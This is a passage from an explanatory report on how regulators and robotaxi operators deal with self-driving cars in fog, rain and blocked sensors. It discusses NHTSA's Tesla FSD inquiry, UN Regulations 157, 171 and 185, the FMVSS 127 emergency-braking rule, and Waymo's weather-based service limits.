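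Meanwhile, Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD on 21 November. The release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) include better speed handling in bad weather and a new vision encoder, the part of the network that processes camera images. Driving more slowly in rain would help even if the monitor were no better, but Tesla has to test the monitor again because the encoder is new. If NHTSA reaches a conclusion about the versions that crashed, it will have to decide how far that conclusion applies to cars running newer versions.

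### UN rules on automated driving

NHTSA's definition of the alleged defect does not include a required warning time, but UN Regulation 157 comes closer to providing one. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive on motorways without constant supervision but may ask the driver to take over. It took effect in January 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h from January 2023. Regulation 157 does not govern the cars in NHTSA's inquiry, because the United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations and FSD requires constant supervision.

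Under Regulation 157, the manufacturer must declare how far ahead the system can detect other road users, with a minimum of 46 metres for a system limited to 60 km/h. The system must also have a strategy for detecting conditions that shorten this range and compensating for them, which it can do by refusing to switch on, returning control to the driver or slowing down. The manufacturer describes the strategy and the approval authority assesses it. The regulation in effect requires degradation detection but lets the manufacturer choose the monitor. A behaviour oracle could meet this requirement only if its categories corresponded to distances, and Langford's categories do not.

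When the system asks the driver to take over, it must normally wait at least 10 seconds before starting a minimum risk manoeuvre, such as stopping in the lane with the hazard lights on. After a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre immediately. The system remains responsible for driving while it waits. At 130 km/h the car would cover about 360 metres in 10 seconds, so in sudden fog the system can drive safely for that long only if it slows down.

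The 10 seconds start when the system asks the driver to take over, so a system that took 20 seconds to notice fog could still give the driver the full 10 seconds. The rule on detection range is supposed to cover the delay before the request, but it sets no time limit. NHTSA's first interval would be a useful addition to the rule.

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver-assistance systems that need constant supervision and is the closer match for FSD in countries that apply UN rules. The newest UN rule, Regulation 185 on automated driving systems, dates from June 2026 and would take effect around January 2027 on the UN's usual timetable. It covers a much wider range of automated vehicles than Regulation 157 and relies more on the manufacturer's safety case than on fixed distances and times. The UN guidelines that preceded it call for an automated system to recognise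 the limits of its operational design domain and respond when conditions fall outside them. If the domain excludes dense fog, the manufacturer would have to argue, with supporting tests, that the vehicle can detect when fog has become dense.

### Night-time braking and blocked sensors in the United States

NHTSA's inquiry excludes ordinary darkness. The July letter defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, and notes that headlights can deal with darkness and wipers with general rain. A separate US rule covers pedestrians at night.

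Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which NHTSA issued in 2024, requires automatic emergency braking on nearly all new cars and light trucks. The brakes must respond to pedestrians at speeds up to about 45 mph (73 km/h). In track tests in daylight and darkness, the vehicle must stop without touching the pedestrian dummy. The rule set a compliance date of 1 September 2029, with an extra year for some small manufacturers. The car industry's main US trade group challenged the rule in court in January 2025.

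The standard also requires the braking system to check itself continuously for malfunctions, including those caused only by a blocked sensor, such as a camera covered in mud or snow. When it finds one, it must show the driver a warning light. Fog and low sun do not block the sensor, so a car could probably comply without being able to detect them. The tests also take place in clear air. Passing them all shows that a car can detect a pedestrian on a dark, dry track, but its maker still has to find out how it performs on a dark road in the rain.

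The standard measures what the car does, while NHTSA's questions to Tesla concern whether the car can detect conditions it cannot handle. Both are necessary. A car that brakes well at night needs fewer warnings about darkness, but even the best braking system will stop working at some level of fog, glare or dirt.

### How robotaxi operators limit service

A robotaxi has no driver to warn, so its operator has to decide in advance when it should not run. In September 2021, the robotaxi operator Waymo received a California permit to carry passengers in rain and light fog. The permit did not cover dense fog, so a person or an automated system had to judge when fog was no longer light.

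Waymo described part of its method in a company blog post in November 2022. Its cars estimate the density of fog and the strength of rain from their cameras, radar and lidar, including from raindrops on the sensors' covers. Waymo combines the estimates into a map of fog across a city. When one taxi meets a fog bank near the coast, Waymo can keep others from driving into it, an advantage that a privately owned car lacks.

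Waymo also acts on official forecasts. On 25 December 2025 it paused its service in the San Francisco Bay Area because of a flash-flood warning. A pause like this costs a day's fares, but it does not depend on the cars' sensors, and no car has to find a safe place to stop during a storm.

Forecasts are less useful for fog, which can fill one street and leave the next one clear. In April 2023, five Waymo cars stopped in a San Francisco street in thick fog and blocked traffic. The cars had detected that they should not continue, which NHTSA did not find in the Tesla crashes, but their best fallback was to stop in the road. Waymo said it would improve how its cars handle fog and where they park.

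Tesla's own robotaxi, the Cybercab, has a broader published limit. Its guide for emergency crews describes operation in moderate rain, fog or snow, according to UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response*. Because "moderate" is not defined in units, nobody outside Tesla can test whether the car recognises worse conditions.
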